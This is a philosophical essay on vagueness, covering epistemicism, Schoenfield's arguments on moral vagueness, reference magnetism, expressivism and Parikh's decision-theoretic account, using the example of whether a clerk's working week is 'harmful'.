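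He also has a reason, independent of vagueness, for considering the second kind. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so if we hold its meaning fixed, even a lucky guess at it counts as safe. To rule out such guesses, we have to consider cases in which the same sentence means something else. This support is limited, since he concedes that the relevant differences in meaning are typically much larger in mathematics than in cases of vagueness.

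Williamson (1997) points out in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that the theory also predicts higher-order vagueness. Suppose the teacher knows that a 61-hour week is harmful. If harm had begun at 61, only weeks of at least 66 hours could have been known to be harmful. So 66 hours is the shortest week she can know that she knows to be harmful, and one further level of knowledge requires 71. For harmless weeks, the limits are 50, 45 and 40. Three levels with a five-hour margin therefore leave some doubt about every week from 41 to 70 hours, almost the whole range over which our speakers hesitate. This match depends on the figures we chose, but it illustrates how people could hesitate about verdicts they are in a position to know.

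### Semantic plasticity

The argument requires a word's boundary to move when people use the word slightly differently. Philosophers call this *semantic plasticity*, a term from John Hawthorne. Domosławski gives a natural reason to believe in it. Large changes in use change what a word means, and we can break any large change into small ones, so small changes in use should produce small changes in meaning.

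This shows only that some of the small changes must have an effect. Suppose that usage drifts in a thousand small steps and the first harmful week moves from 48 hours to 64. The boundary might move by about a minute at each step, or it might jump by eight hours at two widely separated steps and stay where it is at all the others. If it jumps, a slight change in usage would usually make no difference, and the teacher's verdict on a 58-hour week would usually be safe. Steady movement of the boundary seems more plausible, because nothing obvious would make two of the thousand steps special, but it is a further assumption.

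Adam Sennet raised a different problem, which Domosławski also discusses. Sennet argues that an omniscient speaker could keep the meaning of a word such as "rich" from shifting without making the word any less vague. If so, semantic plasticity cannot fully explain vagueness.

### Whether more data would help

Kerr and Scharp ask whether the ignorance is permanent. They quote a passage in which Williamson says that an epistemicist has no special reason to assert or deny that a being with unimaginably greater cognitive powers could know the verdict on a borderline case. They therefore interpret "cannot know" as a claim about what humans are physically able to do, like the claim that we cannot travel to another solar system, and such claims can become false. They find four reasons in Williamson for thinking that we cannot know the boundaries, and reject all of them.

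One reason a learner might not come to know the boundary is that nobody can survey the whole pattern of use. The teacher cannot even survey her own use, since what she means by "harmful" also depends on what she would say in other moods and circumstances. Asking more questions helps, especially if the learner asks many people about many kinds of work. Kerr and Scharp add that technology companies already collect enormous amounts of data about how people speak and behave, and have algorithms to process it. No survey will be complete, but the obstacle seems to shrink as the survey grows.

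Another ground is that use varies across nearby possibilities, as in the margin-for-error argument. Data cannot change the fact that people could have spoken differently, but it can make a learner's beliefs depend on how they do speak. Suppose harm begins wherever half of all speakers say it does. A learner that collected about 2,500 answers could locate that point to within an hour or so. If usage had been slightly different, the answers would have been different too, and so would the learner's estimate. Its margin for error would be about one hour instead of five. The variation is an obstacle only to someone who cannot keep track of it. Williamson's explanation is that we cannot keep track because we cannot survey the whole pattern of use, so if the first ground fails, much of this one does too.

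But Williamson also holds that we do not know how use determines meaning, and more data would not change that. Even with a complete response curve, we would have no reason to choose one percentage of "harmful" answers over another as the boundary, and the boundary might depend on use in a much more complicated way.

Kerr and Scharp reply that linguists know a good deal about how use determines meaning. Linguists test their theories mainly against native speakers' judgments about whether one sentence implies, contradicts or means the same as another. For example, "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" implies "he buttered the bread in the kitchen", and the philosopher Donald Davidson explained this by treating both sentences as descriptions of an event. If judgments like these determine meaning, a slight change in how people classify particular cases will not change a word's meaning.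 Kerr and Scharp conclude that meanings are much less fragile than Williamson thinks, and that a word has the same boundary in every nearby possibility.

This reply does not help a learner find the boundary. Competent speakers agree that if 60 hours harm the clerk, so do 61, and that no week is both harmful and not harmful. They would agree on both points whether harm began at 52 hours or at 58. Kerr and Scharp anticipate the objection that knowing where a boundary lies is different from the knowledge linguists provide. They answer that linguists' theories do assign definite extensions to words, and that the burden of proof is now on the epistemicist. But we can accept that "harmful" has a definite extension and still have no way to tell whether it includes a 57-hour week.

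They also count patterns of classification among the facts that determine meaning. Those patterns do bear on a 57-hour week, but relying on them brings back the original difficulty. If people's verdicts on particular weeks help to fix the boundary, slightly different verdicts might have moved it, and we would still need to know how many people have to call a week harmful before it counts as harmful.

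The remaining ground is that speakers sometimes misapply words. People misjudge one another's size, for instance, so some of those they call thin are not thin. More data helps with some errors. If a speaker calls 50 hours harmless because she believes that long hours have no effect on the heart, the learner can give her the medical evidence and ask again. If everyone makes the same mistake, however, asking more people will only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong answer. And if the mistake concerns harm itself, we can't recognise it as a mistake without already knowing which weeks are harmful. We could ask what speakers would say if they had perfect information, but Williamson objects that normal speakers could not handle all the measurements and statistics. A speaker who could handle them might already know the answer. Kerr and Scharp consider these errors irrelevant because people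 who misclassify things still agree about what implies what, but, as before, agreement about implications does not locate the boundary.

### The Ultimate Dictionary

If vagueness is ignorance that we cannot overcome, and technology lets us overcome it, then technology will end vagueness. Kerr and Scharp think this is the most plausible reply for a committed epistemicist, but they prefer to give up the claim that the ignorance is permanent. On their view, *technological epistemicism*, vagueness is ignorance of sharp boundaries, and this ignorance decreases as our data and methods improve. They do not claim to know that the view is true. They suspect that only some vagueness is ignorance, in which case "harmful" has sharper boundaries than we now know but not perfectly sharp ones.

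They imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app tells you that it is lavender. No such app existed when they wrote. A current chatbot will answer the question from a photograph, but we would still need a reason to think that it draws the line between mauve and lavender in the right place.

Their orchid example has the same problem. Botanists know a plant's genetics and biochemistry but cannot tell whether it counts as an orchid. An algorithm trained on experts' classifications then predicts that it does. According to Kerr and Scharp, the plant is now known to be an orchid, and the word has become less vague. They stipulate that the plant really is an orchid, so the prediction is correct. Without the stipulation, we would know only that the algorithm had extended the experts' past verdicts to a new case. With other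 training data, it might have extended them differently. A classifier that has to answer "orchid" or "not orchid" will also draw a line somewhere even if the word has no sharp boundary. A learner trained on the verdicts of the clerk's colleagues would give a verdict on 57 hours for the same reason.

Kerr and Scharp add that even a correct app might not give people knowledge of a boundary. On many accounts, knowing something requires believing it, and they doubt that people will believe a machine about the boundaries of their own words unless it can explain its answers in terms they understand. They suggest an "Explain Answer" button based on SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributed to a classifier's output. For the plant, the explanation might include its narrow leaves and the colour of its flowers.

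For the clerk, the explanation might be that his hours contributed most to the verdict and his age a little. That would explain why the classifier put a 57-hour week on the harmful side of its own line, but not why the line should be there rather than at 59 hours. Some people might still find the explanation convincing. Their belief would meet Kerr and Scharp's condition, but it would be knowledge only if it were also true and not merely lucky.

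### MacFarlane's case against hidden boundaries

In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) argues that vague words do not have unknowable boundaries. He warns that denying that every statement is true or false is not enough to avoid such boundaries. If it is neither true nor false that some weeks are harmful, there is still a first week of which "harmful" is true, and we do not know which week that is. If truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, there is a first week that is harmful to degree 1, and we cannot find that either. Anyone who accepts these boundaries must explain why they are hidden, and could use the same explanation to defend the simpler classical theory, so critics of that theory have to object to the hidden boundaries themselves.

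MacFarlane begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that when we say something to someone, we intend her to recognise what we mean. He infers that a speaker intends everyone in the conversation to know what she is asking them to accept. This alone does not rule out hidden boundaries. We can understand the claim that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing either height. In the same way, we could understand "George is tall" as the claim that his height exceeds the threshold for tallness, whatever that is.

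The difficulty arises because speakers can use the same word more or less strictly. MacFarlane describes eleven apples on a table, from 52 to 92 millimetres across. Someone can ask for "the large apple", meaning only the biggest, or for "a few of the large apples", implying that several are large. Neither request misuses the word, so if there is a threshold, it must depend on the speaker's purposes at the time. But the speaker usually has no exact threshold in mind, so her listeners cannot identify it as the one she intends. They might identify it as "the threshold that applies in this conversation", but MacFarlane thinks that is not enough for understanding. If I say "that's a nice one" without giving you any clue what I mean, you do not understand me just because you can describe the thing as "whatever he is referring to". He concludes that a threshold nobody can know has no role in communication,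 and that theories of meaning should not include one.

An epistemicist can best reply that the two cases differ in how much the listener knows. If I give no clue to what I mean by "that", you cannot rule anything out. If I ask for a large apple, you know that the 92-millimetre one will do and the 52-millimetre one will not, which is usually enough for you to do what I want. My purposes and our shared habits could still determine an exact threshold that neither of us can work out, just as they determine many other things about our conversation that we never notice. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, suggests that one of the deepest sources of resistance to his view is the idea that all truths are cognitively accessible, and MacFarlane seems to rely on a version of this idea for truths about meaning.

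This reply explains how people could communicate despite a hidden threshold, but not what the threshold adds to their communication. Epistemicists have to say that the threshold instead makes statements true or false, as classical logic requires. MacFarlane does not think classical logic requires this. On his theory, which replaces thresholds with partly undecided plans for using words, a 57-hour week can be "harmful or not harmful" without either answer being settled. The dispute is therefore partly about whether we can keep classical logic without hidden boundaries.

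"Harmful" may also be less flexible than "large". If a manager with rosters of 45, 58 and 66 hours complains about the 66-hour roster as "the harmful one", a doctor could tell him that he has overlooked the harm in the 58-hour roster. Someone who asked for "the large apple" would be less likely to accept that he had overlooked another large one.

MacFarlane also cites evidence from Stephen Schiffer that does not depend on this flexibility. If our hesitation were ordinary uncertainty about a hidden threshold, it should combine as probabilities do, but it does not. Suppose that Sam is a borderline case of being tall, bald, smart and funny, and that we give each description a probability of one half. If the thresholds are independent, the probability that all four apply is 1/16, so we should be fairly confident that Sam is not a tall, bald, smart and funny man. In fact, we are about as ambivalent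 about the combination as about each part. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, notes that our reluctance to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full" does not feel like our reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. Dorr thinks that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer yes or no about the glass.

An epistemicist can answer that people are often poor at combining probabilities, and that we cannot tell from how our hesitation feels whether there is a fact we don't know. These answers defend the theory but give no further reason to believe it. The case for a cut-off still rests mainly on classical logic.

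### What an epistemicist should tell the learner

By asking competent speakers, a learner that knows nothing about "harmful" can learn that working weeks of up to 50 hours are harmless for the clerk and that weeks of 61 hours or more are harmful. It can also learn which reasons people accept for calling something harmful, and where they begin to hesitate. This is what Williamson means by understanding a word, and the learner then understands "harmful" as well as its teachers do.

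Questions about weeks of 51 to 60 hours are less useful. Matching a teacher's cut-off of 58 would not make the learner correct, and even a learner that happened to settle on 56 would not know it was correct. An epistemicist should advise the learner to treat its verdicts in this range as guesses.

But some guesses are better than others. Suppose the learner knows that harm begins somewhere from 51 to 61 hours and considers all eleven starting points equally likely. It should then be 91 per cent confident that a 60-hour week is harmful, since ten of the eleven make it so, but only 9 per cent confident that a 51-hour week is. The equal weights are an assumption, which the learner cannot check without a formula for deriving meaning from use. Schiffer's example also suggests that people do not normally think about borderline cases this way. Even so, an epistemicist can use such probabilities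 to decide what to do. A manager who must choose between 51 and 60 hours has good reason to choose 51, and one who wants to know that the clerk's week is harmless can choose 50.

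## Does anything outside our usage fix what counts as harmful?

On Williamson's theory, how people use the word "harmful" determines its boundary, though we cannot know where that boundary lies. This is plausible for "tall", but many of us think that a whole community could be mistaken about what is harmful or wrong, and that changing how people talk would not change how an employer is morally permitted to treat a clerk. If so, something other than usage must help to fix what these words apply to.

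### Two towns and one word

Schoenfield uses an apple to introduce the contrast between borderline colors and borderline moral cases. In 1924, James Hutton Kidd crossed a Red Delicious with a Cox's Orange Pippin, could not decide whether the result was red or orange, and called it Kidd's Orange Red. Even a devoted apple lover won't worry about whether it is really red, but people do worry about whether they may do something to someone else, even when the act seems to be a borderline case.

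Value words also seem to behave differently from words like "tall" when usage varies. Suppose people in Northtown call a man tall from about 180 centimetres and people in Southtown from about 185. If a Northtowner says a man of 182 centimetres is tall and a Southtowner denies it, they can soon agree that they use the word differently. Now suppose Northtowners call the clerk's week harmful from about 55 hours and Southtowners from about 62. In both towns, people blame employers who impose harmful weeks and expect them to stop. If a doctor from each town discusses a 59-hour week, they appear to disagree about the clerk, and saying that they just use the word differently seems to miss that disagreement.

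Philosophers call cases like this *Moral Twin Earth*, a name Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical make-up, so the inhabitants' word "water" refers to something else. *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) describes a moral version in which the other community also blames people for doing what it calls "wrong", but applies the word to a slightly different class of acts. Intuitively, their word and ours are still true of the same acts, so at least one community is making mistakes.

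This intuition is weaker for "harmful" than for "wrong". If the Southtown doctor explains that her town reserves "harmful" for lasting illness, much of the dispute turns out to come from the towns using the word differently. To keep the intuition, we need to imagine that the doctors agree about every effect of a 59-hour week and that both use "harmful" to decide what employers may do. Even then, the intuition does not prove that their words have the same extension. The doctors may be disagreeing about what to do, which is possible even if their words refer to different things.

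### Schoenfield's argument by elimination

Schoenfield's argument is addressed to *robust moral realists*, who believe that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world and that moral truths are necessary. She argues mainly about "permissible", and her argument has roughly this form:

1. Moral vagueness comes from our language, from our ignorance or from the moral facts.
2. If it comes from language alone, then slight changes in usage either move the extension of "permissible" (a *shifty* account) or leave it where it is (a *rigid* account).
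3. A robust realist cannot accept a shifty account.
4. A rigid account makes the moral facts vague after all.
5. A robust realist cannot trace the vagueness to ignorance either.
6. Therefore, if robust realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the moral facts are vague.

One of her examples is a series of cases in which cutting off one person's arm would save other people's lives. It is impermissible to do this to save one life and permissible to do it to save a billion, but no particular number of lives seems to make the difference. A learner with a perfectly consistent teacher could find the teacher's number in 30 questions by repeatedly halving the range, but we would still want to know whether that number was right.

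Schoenfield admits that the list in the first premise may be incomplete, since vagueness might come from language and ignorance together. Some moral theories also leave no moral vagueness to explain. For example, if we always had to produce the most pleasure, and there was always a precise fact about which act did that, there would be no borderline cases of permissibility. Schoenfield offers no positive defence of vague moral facts, and suggests that readers who cannot accept them should give up either robust realism or moral vagueness.

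### What a survey could settle

On a shifty account, a 59-hour week could be "harmful" in Northtown and "harmless" in Southtown. A realist can't say that the week stops doing harm at the town boundary, so she has to say that the towns use one word for two slightly different properties. This is consistent with realism, but Schoenfield thinks it makes nonsense of moral deliberation.

Her example is a couple who are considering an abortion at 150 days, because the pregnancy would make them miss a holiday. They agonise over whether it is permissible. Then a linguistic anthropologist arrives with folders of data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are expert philosophers of language, work through the folders overnight and find that every reading consistent with local usage permits the abortion. They are relieved, and Schoenfield thinks they should not be, because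 statistics about a word cannot resolve a moral doubt. (She allows that some obligations depend on convention, as those about rudeness do.)

A learner that asks thousands of teachers the same question is doing the anthropologist's job, and it can use their answers in two ways. It can treat them as testimony about harm from people who may be mistaken, but who may also have noticed something about the clerk that it has missed. Or it can treat them as usage data, which matter even if no teacher has noticed anything, because usage helps determine what "harmful" means. Schoenfield objects to the second use. On a shifty account, that use is legitimate, and asking more questions would lead the learner to the correct answer wherever usage settles the matter, though there would be no correct answer where usage leaves it open.

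Several critics deny that the couple could learn so much from the folders. Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral Realism and Semantic Accounts of Moral Vagueness*, argues that Schoenfield wrongly assumes that linguistic data can settle borderline cases. If nearly everyone in the survey answers "permissible", the case was never borderline, and the couple did not fully understand how their community uses the word. If the answers are divided, it is vague how large a majority would be enough to settle the case. A survey also records what people say at one time, which may not match the rules they have followed over a long period. Abasnezhad mentions Pluto here, which we no longer count as a planet.

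This shows that surveys would not answer the hardest questions, but Schoenfield's objection needs only one moral question that a survey would answer. She points out that, on a shifty account, people could reasonably be unsure about a case that usage does settle. For example, a competent speaker in Northtown may not know that 97 per cent of her neighbours would call a 60-hour week harmful. It would still be odd if learning this from a survey could end her doubts about what her employer may demand.

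Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the epistemicist treatment of moral terms against Schoenfield. According to Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, Hawthorne's complaint is that Schoenfield conflates two kinds of knowledge. We might learn from usage data which property a word picks out without learning whether a particular act has that property. Hawthorne makes a related point, that we can know a fact under one description but not under another. He lets "Roger" name the number 1 if he is happy and 0 if he is not. If he is happy, "Roger is 1" arguably says only that 1 is 1, which everyone knows, but someone who can't tell whether he is happy won't know that the sentence is true. Similarly, if a week's being harmful to the clerk were the same thing as its being at least 56 hours long, a learner would already know that a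 57-hour week is at least 56 hours long, but still not know that it is harmful.

That explains how a learner could have half of what it needs. But the anthropologist's folders seem to contain the other half, because they show that the word "permissible" applies to this act. Someone who knows that and understands the word can infer that the act is permissible. Hawthorne's point would block this inference only if no amount of usage data could reveal which acts a word applies to.

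Wen tries to show this by arguing that usage contributes to a word's reference without completely determining it, much as people contribute to global warming without controlling how far temperatures rise. The analogy doesn't quite fit, because we can measure a temperature without controlling it, and the couple wanted to find out what "permissible" refers to, not to change it. If the other factors that help determine reference are also facts about how the community talks, or about its history, a better-equipped anthropologist could add them to the folders.

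Wen's positive theory uses Gareth Evans's account of names. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, supposedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report. On Evans's account, speakers associate a name with a file of descriptions, and when enough of the file fits something else, the name refers to that instead. Wen suggests that people who call an abortion at 150 days "permissible" add to such a file and may eventually change what the word refers to. Like the supervaluationists, Wen counts a borderline sentence as neither true nor false.

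If this is right, the learner's questions gather evidence about a meaning that the teachers' answers can change. Suppose that current usage doesn't settle whether 57-hour work weeks are harmful, but so many people call them harmful over the next decade that "harmful" comes to include them. A learner that had always counted them as harmful would have become correct only when the word's meaning changed.

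Wen concedes that robust realists will find this hard to accept, and recommends a minimal realism, on which "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "genocide is wrong". Minimal realists can accept a shifty account, but Schoenfield's conclusion was only about robust realists.

### Properties that attract reference

A realist who wants "harmful" to have the same extension in both towns needs something other than usage to fix that extension. One candidate is *reference magnetism*, an idea associated with David Lewis. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world, and words tend to refer to them even when usage does not fit them perfectly. For example, all our past uses of "green" also fit the property of being green before the year 3000 and blue afterwards. On this view, we mean ordinary green because it is the more natural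 property.

In Sud's simple version of the theory, the correct assignment of references is the one that best combines naturalness with *fit*, which is how far the assignment makes what people are disposed to say true. As an illustration, we can score both from 0 to 1 and add the scores, though the numbers are invented and nobody knows how to measure naturalness. Suppose that three precise properties, with cut-offs at 54, 55 and 56 hours, are equally natural, and that a fourth, with a cut-off at 62, is much less natural.

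| First harmful week | Naturalness | Fit in Northtown | Total | Fit in Southtown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 55 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| 56 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.82 | 1.72 |
| 62 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

A cut-off of 62 hours fits Southtowners' verdicts best, but naturalness outweighs fit with those verdicts, so their word is much closer in reference to Northtown's. As a realist would expect, Southtowners are therefore wrong by the standard of their own word when they call a 59-hour week harmless.

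But the table also illustrates why Schoenfield thinks that magnetism can't explain moral *vagueness*. In Northtown, three properties tie for first place, so it is unclear whether weeks of 54 and 55 hours are harmful. In Southtown, people are slightly more inclined to call those weeks harmless, which breaks the tie and gives their word an exact cut-off at 56 hours. So a small difference in usage still changes what "harmful" applies to, and an anthropologist could again settle whether a 55-hour week is harmful by finding out which town's usage a community follows.

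Realists could insist that usage never breaks such ties. Then "harmful" would remain vague between the three properties even if everyone in both towns firmly agreed that 55 hours were harmless. Schoenfield objects that nothing speakers did could then make the word precise, so the vagueness would no longer come from their language. She adds that magnetism is supposed to pull a word from a less natural property towards a more natural one, and should have no effect when usage already fits a perfectly natural property.

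Under magnetism, the learner's questions are evidence of roughly which property the teachers are talking about, and a few clear cases may be enough to establish that. Further questions about particular weeks can mislead the learner, because if it matches Southtown's verdicts perfectly, it will be wrong about every week from 56 to 61 hours. To be correct, it would have to investigate harm itself, and ask the teachers for reasons and evidence more than for verdicts. It would also need grounds for believing that the world contains a natural division near 56 hours, and a risk of illness that rises smoothly with the hours is no evidence of one.

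People discussing AI alignment online, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, have a similar disagreement. One side claims that "human values" refers to a precise pattern in the world, which a system could describe correctly or incorrectly. The other holds that alignment can only ever be good enough.

The existence of a pattern is not enough to establish the first claim, because there are several patterns, including what people choose and what they would choose after long reflection. Magnetism would select one only if it were much more natural than the others. If two were equally natural and fitted usage equally well, "human values" would be vague between them, and a system that had described one perfectly would not have found a unique referent. Even if there were a single best pattern, people's answers might depart from it systematically, as Southtown's verdicts do.

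People who say that alignment is only ever good enough can still accept that there is a pattern. Someone can believe that harm begins at exactly 56 hours and be satisfied with a system that puts the line at 57, because to her "good enough" means near the true line. If there is no true line, "good enough" has to mean something else, such as acceptable to the people the system affects.

### Meaning fixed by what we do with a word

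Another explanation of why moral terms keep referring to the same thing comes from *conceptual role semantics*, which Ralph Wedgwood applied to morality. On this theory, a word's role in our reasoning fixes what it refers to. When we judge that an act is wrong, we go on to blame whoever did it, so "wrong" refers to whatever property makes that step most reasonable. "Wrong" does not mean "disapproved of by the mayor", because it would often be unreasonable to blame people for doing something the mayor disapproves of.

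Sud uses this theory to answer Schoenfield. Under magnetism, reference depends on people's verdicts on particular cases, weighed against naturalness. In Sud's version of conceptual role semantics, those verdicts have no effect on reference. Northtown and Southtown both blame people for doing something "wrong", and this shared role alone determines what the word refers to. The towns can therefore apply the word to different acts without changing its reference or breaking any ties.

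The theory also allows for vagueness. Suppose it is unclear whether we may amputate a bystander's arm to save five people. Sud imagines two precise properties, wrong₁, which this act has, and wrong₂, which it lacks. Sud argues that it would be incredible if one of these determinately made blame more reasonable than the other. Either they make blame equally reasonable, or it is unclear which makes it more reasonable, perhaps because "blame" is vague too. In both cases, "wrong" is vague even though wrong₁ and wrong₂ are precise.

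Schoenfield had argued that this kind of theory brings vagueness back into the facts. Her test is whether vagueness would remain in a perfect language, one with only the words needed to describe fundamental reality completely. A realist will want moral words in that language. If those words refer to whatever makes certain reasoning correct, and it is unclear what does, the perfect language is vague too. Abasnezhad objects that this simply assumes vagueness in ordinary language carries over into the perfect one.

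Sud has a counterexample to the test. Suppose we invent the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulate that one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, without saying which is which. Both words refer to fundamental properties, and sentences that use them are indeterminate, but nobody would conclude that electrons are vague. The test should therefore use a language in which every word has a definite reference. Such a language could contain separate words for wrong₁ and wrong₂, even if humans could never learn to speak it. If people did speak it, they might blame someone very slightly more for doing what is wrong₂ than for doing what is wrong₁, so the two words would have different uses.

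This is a good answer to the test, but Sud acknowledges that it requires a great many precise moral properties with minute differences between them. Either all of them are fundamental, or they depend on a few fundamental ones that nobody has discovered. Sud argues that any realist who blames moral vagueness on language has to accept this, and that Schoenfield's argument doesn't make it any less plausible. A robust realist therefore has to accept either vague moral facts or an enormous number of precise ones.

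If Sud is right, our learner has been asking the wrong questions, because verdicts on 56 or 57 hours don't affect what "harmful" refers to. The learner should ask whether the teachers, once they decide that a week is harmful, forbid it, compensate the worker or blame the employer. It would then need moral reasoning to work out which property makes those responses reasonable. It could be correct about every week on which the best candidates for that property agree, but further questions would not narrow the candidates down to one. "Harmful" is also a harder case for this theory than "wrong" because its practical role is looser, since we call hailstorms harmful without blaming them.

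### Moral facts that nobody can know

Realists could instead trace moral vagueness to ignorance. But Williamson's explanation of our ignorance relies on semantic plasticity. If "harmful" refers to the same property in both towns, slightly different usage would not have moved the boundary, and a teacher who correctly calls a 58-hour week harmful is not right merely by luck in his sense. Schoenfield concludes that a robust realist who rejects shifty accounts loses his explanation as well. (Abasnezhad draws the opposite lesson: if her objection to shifty accounts fails, realists can be epistemicists after all.)

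She also considers two other explanations. Roy Sorensen suggests that some truths about borderline cases are unknowable because nothing in the world makes them true. His explanation assumes that we know ordinary facts through causal contact with whatever makes them true, but moral realists do not usually think we know moral facts that way. Ofra Magidor and colleagues suggest that a vague word gets its reference by something like a lottery among the candidates. If so, either nobody can find out which candidate won, or the anxious couple could settle their question by learning the result, which is no better than the folders.

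Several philosophers object to unknowable moral facts of any kind. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) uses the example of choosing between saving a friend and saving strangers. You may save your friend at the expense of a few strangers but not of very many, and no exact number seems to be the limit. If the limit were, say, 14, and nobody could ever discover this, nobody could set out to follow it. According to Schoenfield, Dougherty cites moral philosophers who hold that moral facts must be able to guide action. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, reaches a similar result from the claim that people must be able to come to know their reasons for acting if their powers of reasoning are improved as far as possible.

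These objections threaten Sorensen's view more than Hawthorne's. Hawthorne, like Williamson, allows that beings with far greater powers than ours might know the answers, and adds that we could learn the answers from them if we had checked their reliability on other subjects. A person whose reasoning had improved without limit might be such a being. Someone on the shore today with a friend and some strangers to save still couldn't use the limit of 14. But we often can't discover facts that matter to what we ought to do, such as whether a rescue boat is already on its way.

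On an epistemicist view of harm, asking more human teachers about 57 hours would not help much, whatever fixes the boundary. One answer from a teacher who could tell where the boundary lies would be enough, but the learner would have to identify her by her record on questions with checkable answers, and that record might not show that she could also tell where harm begins.

If Schoenfield is right that none of these accounts works for the robust realist, then it is unsettled whether some weeks harm the clerk, and even an all-knowing teacher could not answer yes or no. The correct answer would be that such a week is borderline, and hesitation among good teachers would be some evidence of that. But teachers also hesitate when they lack information, and a learner that hears only the hesitation can't tell whether the week is borderline or the teachers don't know enough about it.

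### Expressivism and borderline cases

*Expressivists* think that the search for an outside standard is a mistake. They hold that someone who says "it is wrong to give the clerk 59 hours" expresses a practical attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral feature of the world. This explains how the doctors in the two towns can disagree in attitude even if their words refer to no common property. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, notes that some of the best-known arguments for expressivism start from this kind of disagreement. An expressivist about "harmful" could treat the clerk's fatigue and risk of illness as ordinary facts, and say that only the judgment that they are bad enough to count as harm expresses an attitude.

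Vagueness creates a difficulty for expressivists, because nearly every theory of vagueness says that borderline sentences differ from clear ones in their truth or falsity, or in whether we can know it. Early expressivists denied that moral sentences were true or false, so they could not draw this distinction. Modern expressivists usually say that "it is true that giving him 59 hours is wrong" means no more than "giving him 59 hours is wrong", and that calling the sentence false means no more than denying that giving him 59 hours is wrong. This lets them call moral sentences true or false without claiming that the sentences describe moral properties.

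But Gamester argues that this way of talking leaves no gap between true and false. Suppose that "giving him 55 hours is wrong" is neither true nor false. Since the sentence is not true, giving him 55 hours is not wrong. But then the sentence is false, which contradicts our assumption. Degrees of truth don't help either. If the sentence were half true, giving him 55 hours would be half wrong, but we were unsure whether it is wrong at all.

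Expressivists can't easily borrow the epistemicist's answer either. They usually explain "I might be mistaken" as a thought about what I would believe if I were better informed or more coherent. This explains how there could be moral truths that I don't know yet, but it doesn't obviously explain how there could be ones that I could never know. Expressivists also have a reason to avoid Williamson's explanation, because it relies on the meanings of words changing with usage, while their own argument relies on moral words keeping the same meaning when usage changes.

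Gamester's solution is to explain moral indeterminacy as resistance to inquiry, meaning that no inquiry could resolve the question. This distinguishes vagueness from ordinary uncertainty. If I'm unsure how much cash is in my wallet, I can count it, so I don't think the amount is vague. Someone who regards the 55-hour week as a borderline case thinks that no counting, medical research or reflection would settle the matter.

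For an expressivist, a teacher's answers are evidence of her attitudes, including what she disapproves of and which facts would change her mind. If the learner adds that she is *right*, it takes a moral position of its own, and collecting more of her answers can't substitute for taking that position. More exchanges can still improve the learner's position if they bring up facts or inconsistencies it had overlooked. But if no inquiry can settle whether a 55-hour week is harmful, the learner has no simple way to find this out, because a thousand fruitless questions might mean either that the matter is indeterminate or that nobody has yet asked the right question.

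## Can two parties agree closely enough without a boundary?

Most people who use vague words never look for their boundaries. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines telling someone in a city square to stand roughly here. The speaker points but draws no boundary, even in his head, and the other person still ends up in a suitable place. Wittgenstein was answering Gottlob Frege, who had compared a concept to an area and held that an area without clear boundaries is not an area.

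Wittgenstein gives the instruction in remark 71 and returns to it in remark 88, where he denies that "inexact" means "unusable". We could draw a chalk line around the spot, and because the line has a width, we could be more exact still by using its edge. Neither refinement helps if the speaker only wants his friend to be in a photograph.

If "harmful" works the same way, a teacher and a learner can agree well enough for their purposes even if neither has a boundary. On this *internalist* account, whether a word is settled depends only on the parties' own judgments, dispositions and purposes.

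### Finding a blue book

Parikh (1994), in *Vagueness and utility*, proposed that we judge vague words by how useful they are. Parikh (2021), in *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games*, retells his main example. Ann phones Bob and asks him to bring her topology book, which she says is blue. She owns 1,000 books, and without knowing it, she and Bob use "blue" differently:

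| | Bob calls it blue | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann calls it blue** | 225 | 25 |
| **Ann does not** | 75 | 675 |

If Ann had not mentioned the colour, Bob would have looked at about 500 books on average. As it is, he starts with the 300 that he calls blue. The topology book is among them with a probability of 90 per cent (225 out of 250), and he then finds it after about 150 books. Otherwise he looks through all 300 in vain and then through half of the remaining 700, which makes 650. His average is

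0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 650 = 200.

If Bob and Ann had agreed exactly on which 250 books were blue, he would have checked 125 books on average. Their disagreement means he checks 75 more, but that is still 300 fewer than he would check without the word.

We can also calculate how much Ann and Bob can disagree before her word stops helping him. Let q be the chance that Bob calls a book blue if Ann does. Bob's average is 650 − 500q, which is below 500 whenever q is above 0.3. Since Bob calls 30 per cent of the books blue, Ann's word helps him if the books she calls blue are even slightly more likely than the average book to look blue to him. If they were less likely, he would do better to ignore her.

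As van Deemter points out in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, Ann and Bob each have a sharp line between blue and not blue, so the example is about mismatched words and not yet about vague ones. Van Deemter argues that Bob would do better with a vague concept, because he could recognise some books as borderline blue and look at those next if his first search failed. If there are 100 borderline books, including all 25 that only Ann calls blue, an unlucky search takes about 350 books instead of 650, and the overall average falls from 200 to 170. Hesitation was a nuisance to a learner looking for the teacher's cut-off, but it helps Bob because it shows him where Ann might disagree with him.

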